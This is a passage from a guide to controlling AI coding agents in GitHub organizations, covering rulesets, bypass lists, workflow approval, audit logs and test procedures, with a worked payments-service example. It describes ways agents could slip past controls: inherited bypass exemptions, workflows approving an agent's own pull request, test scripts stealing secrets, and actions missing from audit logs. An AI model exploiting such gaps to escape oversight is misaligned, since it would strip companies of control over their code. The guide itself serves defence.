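The GitHub app's repository list limits what the app can reach, but it doesn't stop a developer from sending other code to Claude's cloud sessions from a laptop. If a developer runs `claude --cloud` in a copy of a repository that lacks the app, Claude Code uploads the local files, according to Anthropic. A full upload includes the history of every branch. The session can push back to GitHub if the developer's GitHub connection has push access to the repository. A company that wants to keep certain code out of these sessions has to withhold the cloud sessions permission from the people who work on it, which also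 stops them from using cloud sessions for anything else.

### Rules that bind every agent

A company that uses several agents can rely most on the rules that GitHub's servers apply to every push and merge. A ruleset on main can block direct pushes and require approvals, code-owner review, passing tests and a code scanning result. These rules apply to people as well as to Copilot, Claude, Codex and Cursor's agents. GitHub also checks every credential's permissions, so a token with read-only access to a repository can't push to it, whatever program uses the token.

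Copilot's limits on pushing, approving and merging don't apply to agents that run on other companies' servers, and the hold on CI workflows may not either. An administrator who writes rules for main assuming that agents can't merge is relying on a limit that applies only to Copilot.

Bypass lists are the main weakness in the rules that apply to everyone. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to add individual users to a repository ruleset's bypass list, according to GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming* (2026). Before that, they had to create a team or role to exempt one person. This makes it easier to grant personal exemptions, which Claude sessions may inherit. It is safer to give emergency access to a separate account that nobody uses for everyday work or connects to an agent.

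### A payments service and a documentation site

Suppose the shop has one organization and wants to use Copilot in two of its repositories. One contains the payments service, which charges customers' cards. The other contains the documentation site, which tells staff how to do things such as handle returns and book leave. The shop can restore an earlier version of the site in minutes. The organization owner labels the payments repository "agent-risk: high" and the documentation repository "agent-risk: low".

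Suppose someone approves a workflow run within an hour, tests and scans run in parallel and take 15 minutes, and the payments team reviews a change within three hours.

| Setting | Payments service | Documentation site | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | On | On | None |
| Claude and Codex as partner agents | Off | Off | None |
| Automations | Off | On | A person must start each payments task |
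| Workflow approval | On | Off | 1 hour per push to payments |
| Code scanning result | Required | Not required | 15 minutes per push to payments, alongside the tests |
| Required approval | One from the payments team | One, which Copilot code review can give for ordinary pages | 3 hours for payments, a few minutes for pages |
| Code-owner review of workflow and instruction files | Required | Required | Up to a day, only if those files change |
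| Deployment key | Only for workflows on main | Only for workflows on main | None |
| Direct pushes to main | Blocked | Blocked | None beyond the pull request |

A typical payments fix takes 4 hours and 15 minutes to get through these steps, on top of Copilot's working time. If the reviewer asks for a correction, Copilot pushes again and the fix repeats the steps, bringing the total to 8 hours and 30 minutes. That is a long time for a one-line change, and the team will be tempted to turn off workflow approval to save an hour each time. It should first try to shorten the wait, perhaps by having the developer on call check for waiting runs several times a day. If someone approved each run within ten minutes, the same fix with one correction would take 6 hours and 50 minutes.

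The one-hour delay protects a key that the payments tests use for a trial account at the card processor. Without the delay, a changed test script could steal the key before the payments team's review. Code scanning adds no time here because it runs alongside the tests.

Automations are off in the payments service because the shop wants a developer to choose each task and read the text Copilot will work from. On the documentation site, a weekly automation can look for broken links. The partner agents are off because switching them on would give them access to the payments code too. If the documentation writers want Codex, the owner can connect OpenAI's app only to their repository and prevent repository administrators from adding other repositories.

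The documentation site runs workflows without approval, so anything Copilot adds to a workflow runs immediately. For this reason, the shop doesn't keep any secrets there that workflows on side branches can use. It also blocks direct pushes to main, because Copilot could give a workflow's token write permission. It turns off the setting that lets GitHub Actions approve pull requests, because otherwise a workflow on Copilot's branch could approve Copilot's work.

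If Copilot code review can approve ordinary pages, perhaps only the requester will read them. That is reasonable for a page about booking leave, but not for one that tells staff which bank account to use for supplier payments, because a wrong number there could cost more than many software bugs. The shop therefore excludes the finance pages from the paths Copilot may approve, and a colleague has to approve changes to them.

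The organization also locks the firewall for both repositories. This causes no regular delay, but a build that needs a package from an unlisted address will fail until an administrator adds that address.

### Testing the configuration

A ruleset can look right on the settings page and still not apply to a repository because someone misspelled the repository's label. Giving the agent a harmless task will reveal the mistake. Administrators should run this test in the real payments repository, because workflow approval is a repository setting and a copy might not have it.

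1. Ana asks Copilot to correct a spelling mistake in the README and another in a comment in a workflow file, and to open a pull request.
2. She checks that no CI workflow has run. The "Approve and run workflows" button should be visible.
3. A colleague with only read access mentions @copilot in a comment. Copilot shouldn't respond.
4. Ana marks the draft ready and approves it. GitHub shouldn't count her approval.
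5. Ben approves it for the payments team. GitHub should still block the merge, because the platform team owns the workflow file.
6. Somebody reads the changes and approves the workflow run. The code scanning result should appear, and Ana can close the pull request without merging it.

Claude and Codex need a different test because they can push under other identities. A developer can ask each agent to push a harmless commit to main in a spare repository with the same label, and therefore the same organization rulesets. GitHub should reject the push. The test is worth repeating from the account of anyone on a bypass list. If the push succeeds only from that account, the agent has inherited that person's exemption.

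The audit log then shows whether GitHub recorded what Copilot did. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an enterprise owner can filter it by `actor:Copilot` to see agents' activity over the past 180 days. The log should contain an entry with `action` set to `pull_request.create`, `user` set to Ana, and `actor_is_agent` set to true. The entry's `agent_session_id` identifies the session, so the owner can find other events from the same task.

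The filter may miss Claude's pushes, which GitHub probably records as Ana's own. OpenAI provides usage records for Codex through its Compliance API. A company that uses all three has to look in several places to reconstruct what its agents did in one day.

The owner should also use the test to find out whether the log records changes to the settings. In a spare repository, an administrator can turn workflow approval off and on again, and the owner can search the log for those changes. GitHub's list of events to watch doesn't include this setting. If the changes don't appear in the log, someone will have to check the setting by hand in each important repository.

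The audit log records actions such as opening a pull request, but not the agent's prompts or the commands it ran. In June, GitHub's governance guide said that session transcripts were available only on GitHub's website and that users couldn't export them. In July, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that some enterprises can send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own monitoring systems. In the test, the transcript should show Copilot reading the README, correcting two words and pushing once. If it also shows a call to an outside tool that the payments team didn't know about, the owner should check the repository's MCP connections before anyone assigns Copilot real work.
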